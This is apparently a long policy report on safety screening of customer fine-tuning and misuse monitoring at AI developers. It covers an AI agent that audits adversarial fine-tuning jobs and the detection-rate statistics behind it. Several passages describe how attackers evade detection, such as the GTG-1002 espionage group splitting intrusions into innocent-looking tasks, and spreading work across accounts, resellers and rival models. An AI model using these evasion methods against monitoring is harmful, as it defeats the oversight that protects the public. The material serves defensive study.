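Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these posts whether the files were as clean as their owners believed. The system may still be sensible. OpenAI may apply stricter rules to more capable models, and it may judge what a whole file would teach, which a moderation model reading one example at a time can't do. If so, the moderation model was the wrong way to check the file, and OpenAI could have told the customer that without revealing how its detector works. Microsoft names the category that failed, which could help an attacker but also helps an honest customer find the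 problem.

Screening is harder with reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer doesn't have to supply example answers. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training favours attempts that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists text comparisons, language models given instructions, and computer code as allowed graders. A reviewer has to examine both the problems and the grader, because the problems might be entirely ordinary while the grader determines what the model learns to do with them.

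### The finished model

Testing the finished model can catch problems that nobody could see in the training file. When a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data have two categories each. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, instructions for illegal acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies.

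OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If it asked 100 questions about illegal acts and required 95 acceptable answers, for example, a model that gave six bad ones would fail that category, and OpenAI would block it from deployment even if it did perfectly in the other 12. The guide doesn't give the real thresholds or the number of questions. A customer whose model fails can see which categories it failed and add training examples to correct the problems. OpenAI gives less explanation when it rejects a file.

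Microsoft's software holds a simulated conversation with the new model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories as before. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model, and again Microsoft doesn't charge for the training. Microsoft runs the test in a private workspace for that customer and records only whether the model passed. This helps protect confidentiality, but it leaves little for anyone to study if the model later causes harm.

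Both tests apply the same categories to every customer. Pennyfield's tutor has to discuss trench warfare in history and poisons in chemistry, so its ordinary work comes close to some of the limits, while a model that drafts invoices should never go near them. OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well. Pennyfield could write 200 questions that a fifteen-year-old might ask, put them to the old and new models, and compare the answers. It should use its usual system instructions, since Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may perform worse with different ones.

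The developer also has to test every version that a customer could use. OpenAI saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of the last three passes through the training data. Microsoft says a customer of its service can pause a job partway and deploy the partly trained model, but only after the safety evaluation is complete.

### An agent that audits the job

A fixed test uses much the same questions for every model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini instead tried using an AI agent that could investigate each training job. They told Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, to examine each job and score its risk from 0 to 10. They had considered the more capable Claude Opus 4, but its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material.

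The agent could read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It could run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to what it had found in the data. It could also write and run short programs. It chose the order in which to use these tools and usually finished after about 20 steps.

The researchers gave the agent 13 fine-tuned models. Eight were adversarial, meaning they had been trained to misbehave, and five were benign. The benign models included one for questions about proteins and one trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available text. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones per set.

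A developer would then choose a score above which to reject a job. The table shows the share of adversarial audits the agent got right at different false positive rates.

| Tools available to the agent | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
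| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with a summary of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent detected 56.2 per cent of adversarial cases at a 1 per cent false positive rate when it had all its tools, compared with 23.1 per cent when it could only view the data. It detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, and it could often explain what the attacker had been trying to do. A human reviewer could check such an explanation, which is an advantage over a score alone.

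The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it represents a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. If the researchers had allowed none, detection with all tools would have fallen from 56.2 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Even if all 100 audits had been independent, one false alarm would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5 per cent. They weren't fully independent, because they covered only five models, 20 times each, and models from another five honest customers could have given quite different results.

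The result in the table's second-to-last row is fragile in the same way. Without the ability to run programs, the agent detected only 4.2 per cent of attacks at the stricter setting, but at 5 per cent false positives it did almost as well as with all its tools. A few benign models with very high scores probably account for most of this difference. Egler and colleagues also report the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial audit scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor 1. The agent scored 0.811 with all its tools and 0.849 with only the training data, so the extra tools made it slightly worse by this measure.

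The evidence is stronger that the agent benefits from adapting its test to the data. With the data, the questions and the adapted test, it caught 45.3 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. The standard test alone, which is closest to what a developer might run on every job, caught almost none with no false alarms allowed.

Some of the false alarms were also reasonable. The Kashmiri model's safeguards had been weakened unintentionally, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very useful nor very coherent. Flagging it was a mistake if the developer wants to find only malicious customers, but not if it wants to find unsafe models. A developer that wants to find both needs two different responses, because a company that has damaged its model by accident should get an explanation and another try. However, a persistent auditing agent can also get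 a bad answer from a sound model and wrongly attribute it to the fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, ten agents audited each job separately, and another agent gave a final score after reading their reports. The ten agents could only read the training data and question both models. This caught 49.4 per cent of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for one agent with the same tools. It also required at least eleven investigations per job, and the researchers already thought the cost of one needed to come down.

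An attacker can also try again. If each audit independently caught 56.2 per cent of attempts, someone who submitted three similar jobs would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The developer can prevent this by counting jobs that fail the audit against an account, as it counts flags in ordinary traffic, and by having a person review the account before the third attempt.

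Egler and colleagues don't claim the agent is ready for use, and accept that attackers could still often get past it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They suggest letting a future auditor examine the model's internal calculations and have longer conversations with the model. Other researchers have tried to make the training itself safer, for instance by mixing examples of good behaviour into the customer's data. This could help Pennyfield, whose file contains no refusals, without anyone having to decide whether Pennyfield is honest.

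### Watching the model in use

A model that has passed every test still needs monitoring, because the tests cover only a sample of what people will ask. The developer can run its usual classifiers on the new model's traffic and also compare that traffic with what the customer trained the model to do. If a model trained to comment on schoolwork starts receiving hundreds of questions about hospital computer networks, somebody may have stolen the customer's API key, or the customer may have lied about the model's purpose.

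Fine-tuning might interfere with probes because it changes the activations they read. A developer would be wise to check that a probe still works on each tuned model, or rely more on classifiers that read only the text.

Customers also keep changing their models, and both OpenAI and Microsoft let them fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned. If Pennyfield does this every term, each new version may be only slightly less cautious than the last, but the total change over three years could be large. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this. The auditing study assumed that the model was harmless before training, which is true of a developer's own model but not necessarily of a customer's fourth revision, so the safest comparison is with the developer's original model.

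Hosting arrangements create smaller gaps. Microsoft deletes a deployment that nobody has used for 15 days, but keeps the underlying model, which the customer can deploy again at any time. Customers can also copy checkpoints from one subscription to another. A model might therefore return to service months after its safety test, under a different subscription from the one it was trained in. Microsoft's guide doesn't mention a new safety test when a customer redeploys a model or copies a checkpoint.

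### What a negotiated partnership can add

Developers can't give each self-service fine-tuning job much human attention. OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service after it launched in August 2023. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of 200,000 jobs, the work would take about 50 people a full year. Developers can give that much attention to a few partners who want something more powerful than self-service.

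The documented practice is fairly limited. OpenAI has offered to have a team of its researchers build custom models with customers. Microsoft allows reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only, and interested customers must contact their Microsoft account team. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that this service had moved from preview to general availability, with access still subject to approval. These arrangements let a company choose its partners, but the public guides to them don't set out any special rights to audit a partner, retest its model or withdraw it. The terms described below could go in a contract, but developers are not known to require them.

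A contract could begin by stating the customer's purpose specifically enough for someone to notice a departure from it. For example, "comments on written science answers by pupils aged 11 to 16" would let the developer design a test and recognise unusual traffic, whereas "education" would allow almost anything. The drawback is that products change, so Pennyfield would need a quick way to amend the purpose when it added a subject such as geography.

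If customers named the staff who may upload data, start jobs and deploy models, the developer could trace a bad file to a person. A stolen password would also be less useful, particularly if one person had to approve what another had trained. OpenAI already asks for something similar in its biology programme, where each organisation names a person responsible for insider threats. Approval by a second person may be a weak check at a small company, where the only two people who could fill these roles may be friends.

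Audit rights would let the developer ask where the training data came from, who reviewed it and what the customer's own tests found. They would matter most when the customer holds the records, because the developer would otherwise have to trust the customer's account. But an audit is expensive for both sides, and a hospital may have no legal right to show its patients' notes to an outside company. The contract could name an independent auditor whom both sides accept. Even a thorough audit of the paperwork couldn't replace testing, because it might miss a flaw that shows up only in the model's behaviour.

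The developer would retest the model after any change that could make the earlier results out of date. A new base model, different system instructions or a new tool can matter just as much as new training data. For example, if Pennyfield lets its tutor send messages to pupils' parents, a bad message has different consequences from a poor answer about acids, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer might also retest on a fixed date, because it will have learned about new attacks in the meantime.

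The developer could easily exercise a right to withdraw the model, because it hosts the model and can switch it off. General terms already let a developer suspend a customer, but a negotiated clause could be easier to use because it could let the developer withdraw one model while the customer kept its other services. Pennyfield would reasonably want notice, a chance to reply and a return to the original model, so that its pupils weren't left without a tutor just before exams. If the danger were serious, the developer would need to be able to act first and discuss it afterwards.

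This kind of partnership gives the developer more evidence about an honest partner and more ways to act against a careless one, but a partner that lies about its purpose and prepares for its audits could still deceive the developer. The cost also favours large customers such as banks, which can afford lawyers and a testing team. A charity with an equally good use for the model might never be invited to become a partner.

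### OpenAI closes its self-service platform

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. From 2 July it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can keep creating training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers in which the company gave commercial and technical reasons. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, so customers can usually get what they want by writing a better prompt, which is also cheaper and faster. OpenAI said it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention misuse. There is no good evidence that OpenAI acted to avoid the burden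 of reviewing thousands of customers' models, though it will be glad to lose that work.

The argument is fairly convincing for Pennyfield, which could put the exam board's marking guide and a few good examples into its system instructions and keep the standard model with its safeguards intact. It would lose some consistency and pay for a longer prompt each time. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

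Closing the platform to new customers stops attackers from opening accounts to fine-tune a model, but it doesn't remove the fine-tuned models that already exist. According to a notice added to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), customers can keep using those models until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smallest GPT-4.1 to shut down on 23 October 2026, but its August timetable gave no shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of the full GPT-4.1. Models that passed a safety test in 2025 could still be in use well into 2027, so their traffic needs monitoring for as long as they run.

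Customers who still want to fine-tune a strong model can use other services. Sawers lists Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's Bedrock as still available to business customers in May 2026. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of several OpenAI models, the most capable on its list being GPT-5, though only to invited customers. In February, Microsoft advertised itself as the only company that would still offer GPT-4o fine-tuning from April. It also planned to keep customers' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models running for a year after it stops training new ones.

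OpenAI has released several stronger model families since GPT-5, so a fine-tuned GPT-5 with no safeguards could do less harm than a newer model in the same state. The risk still isn't trivial, because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as capable enough to need special monitoring for biology.

Some customers will turn instead to downloadable models, which they can train without anyone screening the data or testing the result. A company that leaves OpenAI's platform for this reason is no more likely to cause harm than before, but if it does, no developer will be able to notice.

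### When the customer becomes a provider under EU law

A customer that changes a model might also take on some of the developer's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's model counts as a provider.

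Under the guidelines' main test, a modifier becomes a provider if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Developers often keep that figure secret, so customers who can't find or estimate it use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

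Pennyfield is nowhere near either. Suppose its 3,000 examples average 500 tokens, the training goes through them three times, and the model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token:

6 × 100 billion × 4.5 million ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations

That is less than a millionth of the threshold for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at present. A company whose modification did qualify would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company would also take on the heavier duties for such models. Pennyfield may have separate duties under the Act because of what its product does, particularly if it starts grading exams, but those don't depend on how much computation it used.

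A threshold based on computation is simple and spares thousands of small companies from obligations written for the largest developers, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is still safe. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo took a tiny amount of computation, while a company could use a million times as much to teach a model Kashmiri and do little damage to its safeguards. Under the guidelines, neither customer would be likely to become a provider, so the developer that sold the access would still have to find out which model had become dangerous.

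## What monitoring can and cannot find at scale

When few people mean harm, most of the people a detector flags can be innocent, as in the example of Owen's classmates. The number of innocent people flagged depends on how much traffic the developer handles.

### Why most flags are wrong

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, follows from the other three quantities:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

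The numerator is the share of all traffic that is harmful and flagged by the detector. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but still flagged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in a million. Its first filter has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. A second, more careful stage checks whatever the filter flags, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Assume for now that the two stages' errors are independent.

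| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first filter | 95 | About 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 8% |

After both stages, about one flag in 13 is genuine. If a person spends 15 minutes on each flag, review takes about 270 hours a day, or 34 eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends. About 14 harmful conversations a day still go undetected.

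The assumption of independence makes this look easier than it is, because both stages may flag Marta's request for a working exploit as an attack. If the second stage wrongly kept 10 per cent of the harmless conversations that reached it, reviewers would face 10,000 false alarms and more than 2,500 hours of work a day. This is plausible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on harmless security questions.

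The same detector's flags are much more reliable when the abuse is common. If 10,000 of the day's conversations were attempts to write spam, the two original stages would find about 8,550 of them and raise the same 1,000 false alarms, so 90 per cent of the flags would be right. A developer can therefore punish spammers automatically with some confidence, but it can't treat people flagged for weapons work the same way.

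What the developer does with a flag also matters. Refusing to answer 1,000 innocent people a day out of 100 million is a small nuisance, and no employee has to read anything. Banning them would take accounts away from up to 365,000 honest users in a year. A developer can therefore let software block answers at a precision that would be too low for bans or reports to the police.

Adding up each user's flags helps a great deal in theory. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 100 million end users who have one each per day. Over 30 days, the two stages would flag about 30,000 innocent people once, but if the mistakes were independent, only about four would be flagged twice or more. Someone who made 20 harmful requests would be flagged about 17 times. In practice, the mistakes cluster on people like Marta, who do security work every day, so a rule requiring two flags would still catch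 many more than four innocent people.

Fine-tuning jobs are far fewer than conversations, so people could check every flag. The AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested caught 56.2 per cent of adversarial cases at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If customers submitted 10,000 jobs and 10 were adversarial (again, invented figures), at those rates the auditor would find about six of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. If each flag took an hour to check, three people could clear the queue in a week.

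The four jobs that get through are the bigger worry, because each gives an attacker a model that may answer thousands of harmful requests, rather than the one set of answers from a missed conversation. The queue could also be much longer. It would hold about 500 innocent customers at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which the study is too small to rule out.

### Which harms leave evidence in the traffic

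The calculation so far uses a single figure for recall, but recall varies greatly with the kind of harm. A detector that finds 95 per cent of blunt requests for malware may find almost none of the work of a group that proceeds patiently and never mentions its purpose.

Explicit requests are the easiest to find, because all the evidence is in one exchange and a classifier can block the request regardless of who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application named a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell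 access. The flag was more useful for prompting this investigation than for blocking the request. But as Anthropic points out, people who state a harmful purpose openly are often not very sophisticated, so high recall for explicit requests is a poor guide to recall for the most capable attackers.

Some harm is visible only when many requests are compared. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run the characters in a network of more than 20 dating apps whose users were told that everyone was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 recipients. The system instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange.

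A developer couldn't have identified this operation from message volume alone, because an honest companion app also produces millions of affectionate messages. It needs other evidence, such as how the customer obtained its accounts. Anthropic says its broader checks for account abuse often disrupt operations like this one, which relied on resold access. The checks are based on who is connecting and how, so they can work even when every message is innocuous.

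Misuse is harder to detect when people divide the work among sessions, accounts or developers. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others, partly because no single session revealed what the software was for. A Russian group working on a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs, so a reviewer who opened one of those eight would have had no reason to worry.

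Resellers also make monitoring harder. One account that looked like a single user was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The total number of flags on such an account is hard to interpret, since one customer may have caused all of them.

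If a customer divides its work among several developers' models, each developer sees only its own part. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another model to suggest short replies for its human workers, and a third to make pictures. The chikungunya platform began using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. To Anthropic, that would look like a customer who had stopped making those requests. Developers can share what they know, as Anthropic did in both cases, but only after someone notices the problem.

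Cloud companies might be able to fill part of this gap, because they host many customers and sometimes several developers' models. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest combining weak signals of misuse at that level. A possible sign of dangerous content together with a sudden rise in computing use could justify opening particular records, unless the activity fits the known purpose of a verified customer. The researchers doubt whether monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. It is also unclear whether misuse needs enough computing power to stand out.

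Even if a developer can read every word, it may find no sign of harm in dual-use work with a hidden purpose. Anthropic describes one researcher who built an atlas of venom toxins and a program to design new ones, with the stated goal of developing painkillers and antidepressants. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The biology classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. A classifier strict enough to stop these two researchers would also have stopped many people developing medicines.

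Buying parts for a weapons programme can look even more ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to draft requests for quotes, prepare tender documents and look up suppliers, all of which companies do every day. He also had it write briefings for his director that openly described evading European trade controls. If he had written those briefings himself, Anthropic would have had much less evidence.

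Users may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of scientists believed their research was basic or defensive. It concludes that developers should offer their most capable biology models only through trusted access. The institution named in an application can be a warning in itself. But an honest scientist at a similar programme today would pass an interview about her intentions, so vetting applicants depends on what the developer knows about their employers.

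Finally, some harm happens only after the answer has left the API. Anthropic learned that the Yemeni group had test-fired a rocket only because the group came back within hours to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed. Few customers report their results. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

Even so, a developer sometimes sees activity that nobody else can. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about weapons programmes like these from captured hardware and public records, often after the weapon was in use, but Anthropic found the Yemeni programme while the engineers were still debugging it.

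### Who found four cases, and when

Four cases from 2025 and early 2026 give a rough test of this ranking. They are not a random sample, because they include only cases that were found and that someone decided to publish.

| Case | Who found it | How late | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation by three Chinese AI companies | Anthropic | During one campaign; unknown for the other two | In the pattern across thousands of accounts |
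| Espionage by the group GTG-1002 | Anthropic | After several break-ins had succeeded | In sustained activity, split into ordinary-looking tasks |
| FoloToy's talking bear | A consumer group | After the toy went on sale | In what the toy said to its testers |
| Surveillance by an Israeli military unit | Journalists | About three years | In files that Microsoft did not read |

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers do it legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a business customer.

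The prompts looked harmless too. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as Pennyfield might when looking at exam results. The campaign stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and timing, and Anthropic used details attached to the requests to trace them to particular companies and sometimes to named staff.

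Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three at over 13 million exchanges, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic hasn't said when any of the campaigns began, so we don't know how long detection took, even for the one it caught in progress. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own evidence, and Anthropic competes with the three companies and campaigns for export controls against China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Still, the evidence Anthropic describes is specific, and central monitoring ought to be good at finding this kind of abuse.

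Anthropic's monitoring had good recall in the sense that it recognised Alibaba's campaign, but the campaign continued and Anthropic still answered a huge number of requests. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported for all three companies in February. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

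GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to be doing authorised security testing, which is what Marta really does.

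According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, at times making several requests a second. The sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025, after a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims where appropriate. It didn't publish a start date for this campaign either, so outsiders can't tell whether the attackers operated undetected for days or months. A shorter campaign against one or two targets would have produced less activity to detect.

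A detector that counted suspicious techniques would not have put GTG-1002 at the top of its list. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group was dangerous because its software chained the techniques together with little human help.

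In the other two cases, outsiders found the problem. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported that the bear had discussed spanking and bondage and explained how to find and light matches (Fox Business, *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025).

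This looks like a failure on an easy case. The conversations were explicit and should have passed through OpenAI's API, and a developer that reads a customer's system instructions could probably tell that the product is a children's toy. But sexual conversations can be acceptable in an app for adults, so the detector needed to consider the product along with the answer, and a classifier that judged only the text might have let them pass.

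A second possible explanation, more favorable to OpenAI, is that very few children had talked to the bear the way PIRG's researchers did, so the traffic may have contained little for OpenAI to find. The researchers raised some of the sexual topics themselves, in conversations that lasted up to an hour. A product test can show what would happen if a child did the same. OpenAI's old application review had applicants submit an inappropriate input with their demonstration, and a similar review might have found the problem before the bear reached shops.

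FoloToy paused sales of all its products and promised a safety audit, as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported. Within weeks it was selling the bear again. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for the bear, but AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on a platform owned by ByteDance. Both reports could be true if the website described only the default setting. If FoloToy did move to ByteDance, OpenAI's suspension penalized FoloToy but also ended OpenAI's ability to see what the bear was telling children.

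The Microsoft case is about cloud storage more than a language model, but it is the clearest example of what a supplier misses when it doesn't look at content. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022.

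After the report, Microsoft ordered another review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft promises not to open. They found support for parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft had been billing for the storage all along, but invoices don't show whose voices are on the recordings. Classifiers can't replace the journalists' leaked documents and sources inside the organisations.

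The ranking mostly holds up. Anthropic found the two cases in which the evidence was in its traffic and the customer had to use the model heavily, although it found one only after victims had suffered. The supplier found nothing where the evidence was in the customer's own files. The bear fits less well, because its words were as explicit as any, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI missed them or never had them.

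### Why bans are a poor measure

Developers often report how many accounts they have banned, but this number doesn't show how much abuse they missed. If one developer has 1,000 abusive customers and bans 900 of them, while another has 9,000 and also bans 900, both would report 900 bans, although the first caught 90 per cent of its abusers and the second only 10 per cent.

A rise in bans is just as ambiguous. It may result from more abuse, better detection, more customers, a stricter policy or more mistaken bans.

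The number of banned accounts also doesn't show how many people were stopped, because one person or group can hold many accounts. According to Anthropic, a single network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so one successful investigation could produce more bans than a year of work on individual criminals. A banned person may also regain access with a new account. OpenAI learned only after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that the attacker had opened a second account after it banned the first.

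Guru and colleagues faced this problem even with much better data than a simple total. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier things, and the accounts did show more work inside already compromised networks. But they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

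The 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic had banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what each user did. Only 54 of them used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The true proportion could be higher, because the data leave out attackers who hid this stage well enough to avoid a ban.

### Estimating what got through

To estimate a detector's recall, a developer needs harmful cases that it didn't learn about from the detector. It can create them, look for them in a sample of traffic, or hear about them from outsiders.

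A planted test case is a harmful conversation that staff or contractors send through an ordinary-looking account without telling the people who monitor traffic. If the developer plants 200 and its systems flag 170, recall for attacks of that kind is about 85 per cent, plus or minus roughly five points. This tests the whole process, including whether reviewers mistakenly dismiss real cases. Staff need to keep any dangerous answers within the test and make sure nobody reports the test account to the police.

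Planted tests can cover only the kinds of misuse that testers have thought of. OpenAI first prepared mainly for political disinformation, so tests designed then would probably have included little of the medical spam that turned up. Long operations are also expensive to imitate. A realistic copy of GTG-1002 would need its own attack software and willing targets, and a developer could run perhaps a few of these tests a year, too few to calculate a detection rate.

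Reviewers who read a random sample of conversations may find abuse that nobody expected, because the sample includes conversations that no detector flagged. Random sampling works well for common abuse. If one conversation in 1,000 is spam that the filters missed, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten examples.

Random sampling is nearly useless for rare harms. In the illustration above, about 14 harmful conversations a day get past both stages, so reviewers would have to read around seven million to expect to find one. If they read 10,000 and found none that were harmful, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 were harmful, using the standard rule that the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. With 100 million conversations a day, as many as 30,000 could still be harmful.

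The developer can do better by sampling unevenly. Of the 14 or so missed conversations, the first filter flagged nine or ten, and the second stage then wrongly cleared them. They are among about 99,000 cleared conversations, roughly one in 10,000, so a stronger model could reread all of these and pass the doubtful ones to people. This would give a reasonable estimate of the second stage's mistakes. The five that the first filter missed are among nearly 100 million others, and only planted cases are likely to show how often the first filter misses one.

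In a different kind of targeted search, Anthropic went through 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It reports finding about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with notable potential for harm. Because a search like this looks where trouble is likely, it finds far more than a random sample of the same size, but nobody can extrapolate the result to all of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the 35 its detectors had already flagged, a number that would have been a direct, if narrow, measure of what they miss.

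Sampling also means reading innocent people's conversations. It may be impossible where the developer stores nothing or the customer holds the records. The developer would then have to rely on planted cases and on customers who agree to sample their own traffic and report honestly.

Outside reports come from victims, journalists, consumer groups, security companies and other developers. Of the three methods, only outside reports can reveal harm after an answer has left the API. Goemans and colleagues also recommend that developers watch public forums, code-sharing sites and benchmark results for new ways of getting more out of a model, because developers can't predict everything people will build with it.

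Outside reports are more useful if the developer checks them against its own records, because the overlap helps it estimate how much abuse it missed. Suppose it found 300 fraudulent shops in its traffic last year, and independent investigators found 20 that used its model. If 12 of those 20 were already on the developer's list, it probably found about 60 per cent of all such shops, and the true total is around 500. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting the marked ones in a second catch. With only 20 outside cases, the true total could reasonably be anywhere from about 370 to 830.

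The method assumes that outsiders' chance of finding a shop is unrelated to the developer's, which is often untrue. Both are more likely to notice a large, careless fraud than a small, careful one, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate of missed cases too low. Outsiders also find some kinds of harm much more easily than others. For example, a consumer group can buy a talking teddy bear and test it, but it can't enter a weapons laboratory to find out which model the engineers use.

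## Who inside the company reviews customers, and what they can do

After a warning from a classifier, a planted test or a journalist, someone at the developer has to investigate what the customer is doing and choose a response. Software can block an answer or an end user automatically, but staff decide whether to cut off a company that thousands of people rely on. The employees who know that customer best may also be the ones whose job is to keep its business.

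### Nine jobs and their incentives

At a small developer, one person may do several of these jobs. The last column is an inference from each job's incentives, not a finding about any particular company.

| Function | Task | Information it needs | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writers | Decide what customers may do | Real cases, including borderline ones | Vague rules are easier to defend than precise ones |
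| Detection engineers | Build and adjust classifiers | Labelled examples, especially of missed abuse | They often design the tests that measure their own work |
| Frontline reviewers | Judge flagged conversations | The surrounding conversation and the account's history | Closing a case is quicker than pursuing it |
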